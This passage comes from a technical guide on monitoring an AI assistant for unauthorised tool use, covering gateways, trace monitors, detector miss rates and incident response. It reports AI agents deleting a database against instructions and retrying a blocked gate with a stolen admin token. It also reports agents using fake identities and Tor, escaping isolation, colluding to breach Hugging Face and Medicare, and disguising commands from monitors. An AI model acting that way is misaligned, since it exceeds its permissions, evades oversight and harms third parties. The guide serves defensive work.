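| Power at a stated false-alarm rate | At least 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm a week | At least 80%, with a 1% chance of a false alarm a run | At least 80%, with a 5% chance of a false alarm a week across all groups |
| Time limit | Two weeks after the fall | One day after the fall | Two weeks after the fall |
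| Alert budget | 3 false alerts a year | 4 false alerts a year | 3 false alerts a year |
| Action | Compare results by topic, server and version; correct the cause | Stop the latest release or restore the previous version | Send that group's questions to staff until the company finds the cause |
| Owner | Head of customer service | Head of engineering | Head of customer service |
| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the grading rules change | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the questions change | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the groups change |

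The time limit for live answers is two weeks because a midweek drop affects only part of that week's sample. A daily test at 5% significance would cause about 18 false alarms a year, so the fixed set has 650 questions instead of 430 to allow a stricter threshold.

Grading the live answers and the group samples would take about 144 hours a week, or almost four full-time reviewers. If that is too expensive, the company can grade fewer answers and detect only larger drops. If the smallest drop it needs to detect is from 90% to 85%, the overall figure requires about 680 answers a week instead of 1,770.

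When a lightweight test for a changed model detects a difference, software can immediately run the fixed questions without alerting staff. Staff need to act only if the answers are worse.

Before relying on the fixed questions, the company should run them on deliberately damaged copies of the assistant. One copy could use last year's refund policy, another could be told to keep every reply under 100 words, and a third could send one request in a hundred to an older model. The daily run will probably miss the third copy, because only six or seven of its 650 questions would reach the older model. To find that fault, the company would have to send the whole set to each server separately.

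## Unauthorised tool use

Unlike drift, which does its damage over thousands of replies, unauthorised tool use can do damage in a single call, such as one that deletes a database. A detector therefore has to judge individual calls, some of them before they run. Researchers have paid less attention to unauthorised tool use than to attacks on what a model reads. *On Understanding, Identifying, and Mitigating Vulnerabilities in Agentic Large Language Models* (Hossain, Hossain and Ansari, 2026) reviewed 85 papers on the security of agents. About 66% dealt with prompt injection and similar attacks on a model's input, while only four (4.7%) dealt with tool misuse, malicious code and escapes from isolated environments. Much of the evidence on detection comes from companies that tested their own products.

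### Permission, scope and intent

Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is, and the assistant refunds the 39-euro order. Three questions about this call can have different answers:

- Permission: did the system technically allow the call? The order exists and belongs to her, she paid 39 euros, nobody has refunded it yet, and the sum is below the assistant's limit. Software can look up each of these facts, and the call passes.
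- Scope: did the call fall within the task? She asked about a delivery, so it didn't. The payment system has no field for this, so a person or a model has to read her message.
- Intent: did the user want the effect? Another customer might write that her kettle arrived broken and ask the assistant to "sort it out". The policy offers a refund or a replacement, so both are within the task, but a refund is little help if she needs a kettle by Saturday. Her message doesn't settle the question, and the assistant should ask.

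*Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) defines scope as the user's "effective mandate", which covers whatever a reasonable user would think they had authorised. The model that grades the tests considers whether such a user would be surprised or annoyed to read everything the agent did. It scores the action regardless of motive, and an honest report afterwards doesn't improve the score.

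*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tests for unauthorised tool use on harmless tasks, where an agent can do what the user asked and still cause damage. According to a later survey, *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), the benchmark has 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. Deleting the sentence that stated what the agent was authorised to do raised Claude Code's rate of unrequested actions from 0.0% to 17.1%. A company should leave such sentences out of its own tests, because customers never write them.

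In July 2025, a Replit agent deleted a production database, reportedly after repeated instructions to leave it alone. The deletion succeeded, so the agent's credentials must have permitted it, even though it was outside the agent's scope and contrary to the user's intent. An instruction in a conversation doesn't withdraw a permission. If the operators had made the agent's database account read-only during the freeze, the database would have rejected the command, and nobody would have needed to judge what the user meant.

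### Checks at a tool gateway

A tool gateway is software that sits between the model and its tools. For a refund, it could work like this:

1. It identifies the customer from her login session, ignoring anything the model writes about who she is.
2. It checks that the assistant may issue refunds for this customer.
3. It checks the arguments. The order must belong to her, and the amount must not exceed what she paid minus any earlier refunds.
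4. If the amount requires approval, it looks for an approval of this exact order and amount.
5. It runs the call or refuses it, and records the result either way.

These checks are quick lookups. False alarms come mainly from wrong data, such as an order still registered to a customer's old account. Testers can cover each rule with two calls, one forbidden and one permitted, that differ only in the fact the rule checks. A gateway should catch every call that breaks its rules, but it will let through every parcel refund that nobody requested, because no rule forbids it.

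The gateway also has to be the only route to the tool. *Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) tested four coding agents. In one case, a gate refused an agent's destructive request seven times. The agent tried different credentials, including an administrator's token from a backup file, but none worked because the gate blocked the operation regardless of credentials. All seven attempts appeared in the gate's log and none in the log of the simulated target system.

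A company that collected only the payment system's records would miss refused refunds in the same way. Refusals are useful evidence because each one is a near miss, and several in one trace suggest that the agent is trying to get around the gate. In this test, the gate refused requests in only 5 of 90 steps.

### Permissions in ordinary language

Some permissions exist only in prose, such as an email in which a manager lets a colleague approve refunds until Friday. In *Same Operation, Different Permission*, Jing, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can apply such permissions. Each of their 50 scenarios keeps the operation fixed and changes only the evidence of permission. For example, a refund might be allowed while a delegation is active and forbidden after it is withdrawn. Each scenario has two allowed versions and two forbidden ones, so a model that treats every refund as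 forbidden gets half of them wrong.

The test set contained 80 lawful and 80 forbidden requests. Two of the eight configurations classified all 160 correctly. Three others approved 6 to 17 of the forbidden requests and refused 8 to 15 of the lawful ones. Qwen3Guard, a classifier for harmful content, approved 72 of the 80 forbidden requests, so a company can't reuse its output filter to catch unauthorised tool use.

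Blocked calls can also make a model's judgement look better than it is. When Jing and colleagues asked a small model for a structured explanation with each decision, it produced no usable decision for 117 to 124 of the 160 requests. Their software blocks a call whenever it can't read the decision, so formatting failures accounted for most of the forbidden requests it stopped. Forcing the output into a fixed format solved that problem, but the model then approved up to six forbidden requests. A company should count unusable decisions separately from refusals.

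The researchers also took 1,215 test requests from public examples written for policy engines, which are programs that apply formal permission rules, and used the engines' decisions as the correct answers. The best model made 11 errors, and the weakest approved 261 of the 448 forbidden requests. If a company can write a permission as a formal rule, it has little reason to ask a language model about it.

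### Rules after each step

Other rules examine what a call has already done. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built a runtime system for this, which has no connection with the Agent Incident Registry. Each rule names the tool that triggers it, a condition in plain language and a remedy. A rule for the company assistant could have `issue_refund` as its trigger, "the customer did not ask for her money back" as its condition, and "cancel the refund and notify staff" as its remedy. The system works as follows:

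1. After each tool call, software selects the rules that name this tool.
2. The agent compares each condition with its recent steps and the current state of the system.
3. If a condition holds, the agent carries out the remedy and ends the task.
4. It then writes a new rule that will block similar plans before they run.

The researchers tested the system on three types of agent, all running on GPT-5:

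| Agent | Incidents detected | Harmless tasks flagged | Time per check | Duration of harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes and runs code | 542 of 567 | Not tested | 6.9 seconds | Not tested |
| Handles objects in a simulated home | 143 of 143 | 0 of 50 | 8.6 seconds | 1.44 times as long |
| Uses a web browser | 44 of 47 | 0 of 35 | 11.7 seconds | 1.40 times as long |

The detection rates are 94% or higher, but Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the risk categories in the test sets, so the results measure recall on dangers already listed. When a language model wrote the rules, detection fell to 85% for code and 89% for the browser. The false-alarm tests were also small. By the rule of three, finding no false alarms in 50 tasks is consistent with a true rate as high as 6%, which would be about 120 of the company's 2,000 daily refunds.

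The larger limitation is that the system checks a step only once it is complete. In the code test, it detected all eight deletions of sensitive files but could restore none of them. It would also have been too late to save the Replit database unless a backup existed.

### Unusual sequences of calls

A detector can also check the sequence of calls. It can compare them with a written rule, for example that a refund must follow a lookup of the same order, or use past traces to estimate how often each call follows another. Suppose an order lookup leads to a refund 5% of the time, and one refund leads directly to a second 0.1% of the time. A lookup followed by three refunds then has a probability of 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.001, or 5 in 100 million, so the software raises an alert.

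The alert may be false, since a customer who returns three broken cups produces the same sequence. The method also misses the parcel refund, because a lookup followed by one refund is routine. An odd sequence is a reason to read the trace, but the absence of one is weak evidence that the customer wanted the result.

Brömme (2026), in *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes*, cites a system of each type. VIGIL checks traces against written specifications of order, arguments and the flow of values. SentinelAgent represents interactions between agents as a graph and looks for anomalies in it. Brömme's paper is conceptual and gives no detection rates for either. A company considering sequence detection can measure false alarms on a month of its own traces, but it has to plant incidents to measure recall.

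### Tying a request to its effects

The assistant's trace may contain the entry "run script" and nothing about what the script did. The operating system records the files that the script opened, but not why. Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentSight*, join the two kinds of record with eBPF, a Linux feature that runs small, verified programs inside the core of the operating system:

1. One program copies the model's requests and replies at the point where the computer encrypts or decrypts them.
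2. Another records the programs that the agent starts, the files they open and the connections they make. It follows every program that those programs start in turn.
3. Software links an action to a reply if it came from one of the agent's programs, happened within 100 to 500 milliseconds of the reply, or contains the same file name, command or address.
4. A second language model reads the linked record and judges whether the actions fit the task.

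In the researchers' attack test, an agent had to download and build a program. Hidden instructions made it send the computer's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, and the second model concluded that the actions did not fit the task. This shows that the method can work, but one detected attack is not enough to establish its recall or false-positive rate. AgentSight increased running time by an average of 2.9% over three programming tasks.

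AgentSight is most useful for agents that run commands on the company's own computers. When the company assistant issues a refund, outside servers process it, and AgentSight would record only a connection to them.

### A model that reads the trace

A language model can judge scope and intent from the conversation and the tool calls, either before each call runs or after the trace is complete.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that checks tool calls before they run. Reading files and editing them inside the project need no check. For everything else, a fast model allows or blocks each call, erring towards blocking, and a slower pass with written reasoning reviews the calls it blocks. In Anthropic's own tests, the fast stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls and the full system blocked 0.4%. The slower pass also let through some dangerous actions that the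 fast stage had blocked, which raised the share of dangerous actions missed from 6.6% to 17%. A blocked agent receives the reason and can look for a safer method. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and asks a person.

The 17% miss rate is based on 52 real cases in which an agent went beyond its instructions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but overestimated what the user had agreed to. For example, when a user said "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change), the classifier treated this as consent to overwrite the project's history.

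OpenAI's monitor for its own coding agents reviews the full trace of each session within 30 minutes after the session ends, according to IT Brief UK. AiNews reports that the monitor raised about 1,000 moderate alerts across tens of millions of sessions in five months, and that many of the alerts came during OpenAI's deliberate attack exercises. These are OpenAI's own figures and don't include recall.

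Snowflake, a data-storage company, tested its own two-stage monitor on about 12,000 traces from its engineers. The monitor flagged three people. One case was a real incident, in which an agent ended a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two people were doing ordinary development work that resembled a network scan. Three models then reread every trace, and people reviewed those on which the models disagreed. This check would have missed any incident that all three models judged harmless, so the trial gives no reliable estimate of recall either.

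A second trial by Snowflake covered about 6,000 sessions by staff whose job is to attack the company's systems. The monitor at first found risky activity by all of these staff, but raised no alerts once it accounted for their authorisation. A monitor for the company assistant would similarly need information on which employees are authorised to approve large refunds.

### One product, many miss rates

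Several tests of Claude Code's auto mode show that recall depends strongly on which cases are tested. The tests also used different versions of the product.

| Test | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 52 real cases of agents exceeding their instructions | 17% | 0.4% of 10,000 real calls |
| 1,000 artificial attempts to send data out | 5.7% | Not given |
| 1,053 dangerous commands in a study of human approval | 11% | Not given |
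| 253 actions in a stress test | 81.0% | 19.8% |

The first three results are Anthropic's own. BestHub's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* summarises the stress test, which placed authorised and unauthorised targets next to each other. The auto mode stopped 27 of 142 actions that exceeded the agent's authority. The published rates imply that about 51 of the 142 never reached the classifier, because they were types of action the product allows unchecked. The classifier missed 70% of the actions it did check.

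If one in 200 refunds is improper, as at the company, the rates in the first row would produce about eight true and eight false alerts a day. The stress test's rates would produce two true alerts and almost 400 false ones. Neither is a forecast for a shop's assistant, but the difference is a good reason to plant cases that closely resemble permitted refunds.

Human approval may be worse. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports on 1,053 paid testers who had to approve an agent's commands while they worked. The study replaced one request with a clearly dangerous one, and only 13.6% of testers refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to 5% after 50 or more requests. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at risk, and Anthropic was choosing a default for its product, so careful owners of real systems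 might do much better. Anthropic still recommends human review for high-stakes changes to live systems. The fall in refusals over a session is a reason for caution about any objective that relies on staff approval as its final step.

### Three days of unsanctioned activity at AISI

To measure how well models could attack simulated networks, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) switched off the developers' filters against cyber misuse and left the internet open. This gave its agents more freedom than any company should. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 actions beyond the limits of the test, in 10 of 122 runs between 25 and 28 July 2026. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

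In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project. It invented several identities to pressure the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm outside the test.

No agent broke out of its isolated test environment, and AISI had deliberately allowed internet access. The agent behind the malicious code got round some network restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosted the project, by using Tor, a network that hides where traffic comes from. AISI had not told the agents to avoid real people, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. The 10 runs in 122 therefore can't be used to estimate how often a commercial assistant would behave like this.

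AISI discovered the activity on the morning of 28 July, when general network monitoring raised an alert about data leaving through Tor. Staff stopped all the runs within an hour of the alert, but the activity had begun three days earlier. A monitor that read the traces during the runs could have found it sooner, and AISI is now introducing one. The alert would not have occurred if the agent had posted without Tor.

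### A shell can do almost anything

The refund tool does one thing, so a gateway can check its arguments, but a command shell runs whatever text it receives. A rule that allows Python scripts allows anything a Python script can do, including deleting the project or sending it elsewhere. Anthropic found in June 2026 that almost half of active command-line users had written their own standing permissions for shell commands, many of which covered a whole programming language. Auto mode ignores such broad rules because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier.

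A monitor has to check the contents of a script as well as the command that starts it. The agent may have written the script ten steps earlier, or downloaded it. A company can avoid much of this difficulty by replacing the shell with narrow tools, or running the shell on an isolated machine that holds no live data or passwords.

### Borrowed credentials

A credential identifies an account, which several people or programs may share. If the company assistant issues 2,000 refunds from its own account, the payment system's log lists the assistant for every refund and doesn't show which customer requested it. Brömme's paper mentions the older security term "confused deputy" for a program that uses its proper authority on behalf of someone who has none. The gateway should therefore pass on the identity of the person behind each request.

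Agents can also find credentials that nobody meant to give them. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked a coding assistant to review software changes. The project's instructions pointed the assistant to an access token in a settings file, which also held live passwords and a login for the personnel system. In 10 sessions over three weeks, the assistant read the whole file and sent its contents to an outside AI service. When a new copy of the project lacked the file, the assistant collected every setting stored on the computer instead. The account comes from NordLayer, which sells the monitoring product that found the problem.

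Reading the file was permitted and within the task, and connecting to the AI service was normal for a coding assistant. The evidence was in the text sent from the computer. Searching outgoing text for the company's known passwords could have raised an alert in the first session, as could a canary password in the same file. The better remedy is to give the assistant a file containing only the token it needs.

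TechRadar describes another case from NordLayer, in which an employee's assistant could not open internal documents through its official connection. The employee asked whether a new access token would work, and it did. The employee wanted this result but the company presumably didn't, so to detect the problem, a monitor would have to check the agent's actions against the company's rules as well as the user's wishes.

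### Harm divided among steps or agents

Ten refunds of 90 euros each can pass a per-call limit of 100 euros. The gateway can prevent this by keeping running totals for each order, customer and day. Steps of different kinds are harder to connect. The assistant might read a contract and save a summary during one task, then email it during another. Only a record that tracks the contract's text across traces would link these steps.

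Context can also get lost when one agent delegates work to another. Suppose a main agent tells a second agent to refund order 4417. The instruction appears in the second agent's trace where a customer's request would, so the refund looks fully authorised. Anthropic checks the task when the main agent delegates it, while the original request is still available, and checks the second agent's actions when it returns its results. Agents may also cooperate without any official connection. In the AISI runs, one agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

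### Missing records

Suppose every refund above 500 euros requires approval, and the log contains a refund of 600 euros at 14:10 with no approval. Either nobody approved it, or the approval system's log was down. Brömme proposes keeping these cases apart:

| Evidence | State |
|---|---|
| The log contains a matching approval | Observed |
| The log was working and contains no approval | Unobserved |
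| The log contains a refusal | Violated |
| The log was down, or the record is unclear | Unknown |

An attacker can hide a refund by disabling a log if the company treats "unknown" as safe, but treating every unknown as a violation would give staff too many alerts during outages. The company can instead report the number of unknowns separately and hold large refunds while the approval log is down. An "unobserved" result doesn't prove that a refund was unauthorised, because a manager may have approved it by telephone.

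### A monitor can be misled too

An LLM monitor reads text that an attacker may have written. An attacker who puts an instruction to send money in an invoice could also add a note telling the monitor that the finance department has already approved the payment. Even without an attacker, the agent's own explanations can mislead the monitor if the agent has wrongly concluded that the user would agree to an action.

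Anthropic therefore removes the agent's explanations and all tool results, and gives its classifier only the user's messages and the tool calls. Including the removed text made the classifier worse at detecting actions beyond the user's instructions. But without tool results, the classifier can't identify where a value came from. If the agent refunds order 4471 when the customer's order was 4417, the classifier can't distinguish a wrong search result from a number the agent made up. A gateway can catch that error without reading any prose, by checking who owns the order.

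Brömme treats the monitor itself as a target and recommends that a model's opinion never count by itself as proof that an approval took place. In the company's case, only a record from the approval system should count as proof.

### Objectives by reversibility

How soon a detector must act depends on whether anyone can undo the action. Nobody can reliably retrieve an email from an outside mailbox, so the detector has to check it before it is sent. A refund can be cancelled until the money leaves, and a deleted database can be restored if there is a recent backup that the agent cannot delete. The company can make some actions reversible by design. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) tests coding agents in software that rolls back a blocked command and tells the agent why it was blocked. Rolling back a command can undo changes to files, but it cannot retrieve data that has already left the computer.

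A reversible action must be detected, reviewed and undone while it can still be undone. Suppose the company delays every refund by 24 hours. If a bad refund is initiated at 18:00 and a monitor reports it at 18:30, staff who read the alert at 8:00 the next morning still have ten hours to cancel it. The delay lets the company use a monitor that reads the whole trace instead of requiring an alert within 60 seconds.

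Suppose also that 500 of the assistant's 8,000 daily emails go to somebody other than the person who made the request.

| Field | Emails to third parties | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Event | The assistant emails a third party without a request to do so | The assistant refunds an order without a request to do so |
| Time to undo | None | 24 hours |
| Unit | One such email, 500 a day | One call to `issue_refund`, 2,000 a day |
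| Recall at a stated false-positive rate | At least 95%, while holding at most 2% of proper emails | At least 90%, while flagging at most 0.5% of proper refunds |
| Time limit | Before the email leaves | 30 minutes after the end of the trace |
| Alert budget | 15 a day | 30 a day |
| Action | Hold the email until a member of staff approves or deletes it | A member of staff cancels or confirms the refund within 20 hours |
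| Owner | Head of security | Head of payment operations |
| Retest date | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its permissions change | 1 March 2027, or earlier if the model, its tools or its permissions change |

Each monitor would produce about ten false alerts a day. The company also has to decide what happens if nobody answers. An email should stay unsent. An unconfirmed refund could go out after 24 hours, which risks a loss, or be held until someone reviews it, which makes customers wait longer when reviews are slow.

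The test set should contain pairs of traces with the same call, which the customer requested in only one of the two. With 300 unrequested calls of each kind, the pass marks are again 292 for the 95% target and 280 for the 90% target. The test should give separate results for calls that attackers have split across several traces and for traces with text aimed at the monitor. Occasional planted alerts should also test whether staff still read what they approve. One planted refund should be submitted at 18:00 on a Friday. If nobody opens the alert before Monday, the money will have left on Saturday evening, and the company needs either weekend cover or a delay of about three days.

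## Combining detectors and acting on their alerts

An improper refund may get past one detector, but it is less likely to get past three. How much less likely depends on how often the detectors miss the same cases. Catching it achieves little unless someone reads the alert and stops the payment in time.

### What a second and third detector add

Suppose three detectors check the company's 2,000 daily refunds, ten of which are improper. Each detector catches 80% of the improper refunds and wrongly flags 0.5% of the proper ones. If their misses are independent, the chance that all three miss a given improper refund is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.8%, so together they catch 99.2%. If they all miss the same refunds, they catch 80%, the same as one detector.

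False alarms also add up. If the company acts on an alert from any detector, it gets about 30 false alarms a day instead of 10. It can reduce them by acting only when more than one detector raises an alert. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that both misses and false alarms are independent across detectors.

| Alert when | Recall | False alerts a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
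| One detector, used alone, flags the refund | 80% | 10 | 45% |
| Any of the three flags it | 99.2% | 30 | 25% |
| At least two flag it | 89.6% | 0.15 | 98% |
| All three flag it | 51.2% | Almost none | Almost 100% |

If a flag from any one detector is enough to trigger an alert, going from two detectors to three raises recall from 96% to 99.2%. The third detector catches one more improper refund every three days but adds about ten false alerts a day.

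Requiring two flags looks best in the table, but that result depends heavily on the detectors making errors independently. If all three tend to flag newly opened accounts, they will flag the same honest new users, and requiring agreement will remove few false alarms.

Misses can also overlap partially. Suppose 15% of improper refunds look normal to all three detectors, and each catches 94% of the rest. Each detector still has 80% recall, but together they catch 85%, well short of 99.2%. A fourth detector that uses the same evidence would add almost nothing.

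Detectors that read the same text often miss the same cases. In Karne's tests, the open classifiers were more likely to miss harmful requests that the model also failed to refuse. A text classifier and a check of who owns the order are less likely to miss the same cases, because the check reads a payment record instead of the text.

The company can measure the overlap by running all three detectors on the same 300 planted refunds. About two or three of the refunds will get past all three detectors if their misses are independent, and about 60 will if they all miss the same cases. A test set of only easy cases would hide the overlap.

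A cascade, in which a second detector checks only what the first one flags, saves computing power but loses recall. If two detectors each have 80% recall and their misses are independent, a cascade of the two catches only 64% of incidents. The first stage therefore needs a low threshold, so that it passes on nearly every real incident.

### Joining weak signals in one trace

Evidence too weak to justify an alert by itself can become strong when it appears in the same trace. Suppose that two of the 10,000 emails and refunds the assistant requests each day result from an injection. The software looks for three signs:

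| Evidence in the trace | Share of hijacked calls | Share of proper calls | Probability of a hijack |
|---|---|---|---|
| The injection detector flagged a text | 60% | 3% | 0.4% |
| The recipient is new | 90% | 2% | 0.9% |
| The reply to the user omits the action | 50% | 5% | 0.2% |
| All three | 27% | 0.003% | 64% |

The last row comes from multiplying the shares, which assumes that the signs are independent. But new suppliers may use unusual invoice layouts that falsely trigger the injection detector. If 15% of proper calls to new recipients carry an injection flag, instead of 3%, the probability in the last row falls from 64% to 26%.

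An alert that requires all three signs would catch only 27% of hijacks. Alerting when any two coincide would catch 75%, with about 30 false alerts a day. The signs share a trace identifier, so the software can match them and send staff one alert with three reasons instead of three separate alerts.

Incidents that spread over many traces have to be linked in another way, such as by a shared account, document, password or destination. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes an extreme case in which about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, which evaluates AI models, found its evidence in the agents' message board and in about 1,300 transcripts. Someone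 who read one transcript would have seen only a small part of the attack.

According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company detected the attack by using a language model to separate real signals from daily noise in its security records, then correlating those signals. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions in some 6,280 clusters. Reading the actions individually would take a person about 880 hours at three minutes each.

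Hugging Face used AI agents for this analysis too, and says they did in hours what would usually take days. But the commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack records, because their safety filters couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then switched to an open model on its own computers. A company that plans to investigate incidents with a language model should test it on realistic attack records beforehand.

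### Seven points between an event and a warning

Suppose an injection makes the company assistant email a contract to a stranger, and the monitor reads the trace only after the task ends. The response might go like this:

1. Event: the email leaves at 18:00.
2. First evidence: the mail server records the unfamiliar address a second later.
3. Alert: the monitor flags the trace at 18:30.
4. Triage: at 8:00 the next morning, a member of staff reads the alert and decides that it is real and urgent.
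5. Attribution: by 10:00, staff have traced the email to hidden text in an invoice.
6. Containment: at 10:15, they remove the invoice and suspend the assistant's email tool.
7. Notification: that afternoon, the company tells the supplier whose contract leaked.

Staff contained the incident more than 16 hours after it happened. Raising the alert within one minute would have saved no time if nobody read it until morning, but having someone on call overnight could have saved over 13 hours. Staff could also have suspended the email tool at 8:00, before they knew the cause.

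Recall measures only the share of incidents that trigger an alert. If a monitor flags 90% of incidents, staff recognize 80% of those as real, and they contain 70% of the recognized incidents in time, the company contains about half of all incidents in time.

### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. The agents ran without the usual safeguards, in an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They got out, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's production systems. OpenAI's technical report on the incident gives these dates:

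| Date | What happened | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An OpenAI team notices an agent using the message board and reaching the internet without permission | First evidence of earlier escapes |
| 27 June | A security tool raises an alert; staff link the activity to the test but advise that it need not stop | Alert and triage |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service; they rebuild it | Second alert, partial containment |
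| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume | None |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again | New escape |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Event |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | Public notification by the victim |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests | Alert, triage and first containment |
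| 20 July | OpenAI recognises its link to the intrusion and informs Hugging Face | Attribution and notification |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role | Public notification |

OpenAI had evidence of escapes more than six weeks before the intrusion, and an alert two weeks before it. The most damaging failures came during triage and containment. On 27 June, on-call staff correctly identified the source of the activity but let it continue. OpenAI doesn't explain why, but many alarms can seem innocent during a test in which agents are supposed to attack software.

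On 5 and 6 July, staff repaired the service, removed a shared password and blocked the weaknesses they had found. But the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were working together. The repair closed one route but did not change the agents' behaviour, so they found another within about a day of the tests resuming.

The delay on 19 July was shorter. The alert came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. In that time, agents still read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert, and took control of the machine hosting their container. On 25 July, OpenAI stopped all training and use of the experimental model responsible for most of the activity. It found and shut down one more version from the same family on 29 July.

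Attribution was slow because each company held part of the evidence. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its own data. Three days later, OpenAI found Hugging Face passwords among the agents' files and asked Hugging Face to replace them. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights Hugging Face's reply that it had already revoked the passwords because the attacker had used them. Hugging Face's investigators had also seen the address of an OpenAI server. If the two companies had compared such details on 17 July, they might have found the link three days earlier.

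Hugging Face didn't say in its disclosure when its first alert occurred. It has since changed its system so that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The intrusion happened mostly over a weekend, so the change suggests that slow weekend alerting may have contributed.

The attack also showed why detectors shouldn't all depend on the same record. METR found that agents had disguised some of their commands in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, though only on a small scale. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs that its graders and monitors use. If an agent can falsify a transcript, two monitors that read it may both miss an action that a separate network record could still reveal. OpenAI now recommends overlapping, independent controls, including protection for the monitoring system.

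### The replay and the 30-minute rules

After the incident, OpenAI ran its "auto-review" system on records of the agents' work. This system, which OpenAI offers in its coding product, uses a second model to check tool calls before they run if they need special permission. In preliminary experiments, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each record tested. OpenAI also says the monitor it now uses to read its models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

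These claims are about an attack that OpenAI had already studied. The report doesn't give the number of records tested or the false-positive rate, and acknowledges that hindsight helped OpenAI improve its retrospective searches for this kind of behaviour. METR published its findings separately and did not check OpenAI's claims. The replay suggests that the evidence was recognisable, but it can't show how well the same monitors would detect a different attack.

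An earlier alert might not have been enough either, since staff had already received alerts on 27 June and 5 July. OpenAI's new rules address this problem more directly:

- The monitoring system aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after it identifies worrying activity.
- The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If they cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
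- OpenAI is working on software that will stop a test automatically if nobody answers the page.

Under the second rule, staff would have to rule out the danger before letting a test continue. On 27 June, the test continued despite an unexplained risk. If both limits had applied on 19 July and staff had met them, the pause would have come by about 13:03, before the agents read the 956 secrets at 14:43. However, the rules cover monitors of the models' reasoning, and that day's alert came from a conventional security tool.

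Pausing whenever there is doubt will also stop some harmless work, though OpenAI doesn't estimate how often. For the company assistant, a 30-minute pause would interrupt about 21,000 requests if staff had to switch off the whole system, but would delay only about 42 refunds if they could suspend just the refund tool. A separate switch for each tool therefore makes it easier to act on uncertain evidence.

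### The Medicare breach

The Hugging Face intrusion led OpenAI to search its older records, where it found that another agent had entered a website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. The agent was researching medicine spending as part of an internal test. It accessed non-public files behind a statistics portal, but OpenAI found no evidence that it accessed patient records.

KBIA's *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke* (2026) dates the breach to 18 July, but government documents summarised in Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* place it at about 4–5 am on 19 June in eastern Australia, which was still 18 June in UTC. Other reports also give June, so July appears to be an error.

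OpenAI told the Australian government that it had spotted the activity in August, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The documents show that its security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, though somebody at OpenAI may have noticed it earlier.

| Stage | Dates in eastern Australia | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Breach to discovery by OpenAI | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
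| Discovery to email | 12 August at the latest to 10 September | At least 29 days |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 36 hours |
| First reading to closure of the portal | 11 to 15 September | 4 days |
| Closure to public announcement | 15 to 24 September | 9 days |

The first two delays add up to 83 days. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* gives 84 because it counts from 18 June.

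Both sides contributed to the delay. OpenAI sent its warning to a public mailbox that the agency checked once a day and that also received hoaxes, so the genuine warning arrived among many false ones. After confirming the vulnerability, the agency rated the incident "low" in impact. The prime minister's office learned of it on 19 September, nine days after the email. KBIA reports that the government wasn't confident it knew what the agent had done until OpenAI gave a technical briefing on 22 September. An inquiry will also examine why Australian agencies did not detect the breach themselves.

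OpenAI told the government that it had needed the time between discovery and notification for "validating and investigating the facts". Caution has some merit, because a false warning wastes the recipient's time and a public warning can reveal a weakness before anyone has fixed it. But a private warning to the affected agency need not make the weakness public. At a parliamentary hearing on 6 October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised and accepted that it is "better to inform, even with partial information", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

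OpenAI is now reviewing tests as far back as November 2025, which is possible only if the records still exist. A company that deleted its traces after 30 days could not have found the June breach in August, and would have lost May's evidence of escapes before the July intrusion. Privacy is a reason to delete customer conversations sooner, but the company could keep a brief record of tool calls and destinations for longer.

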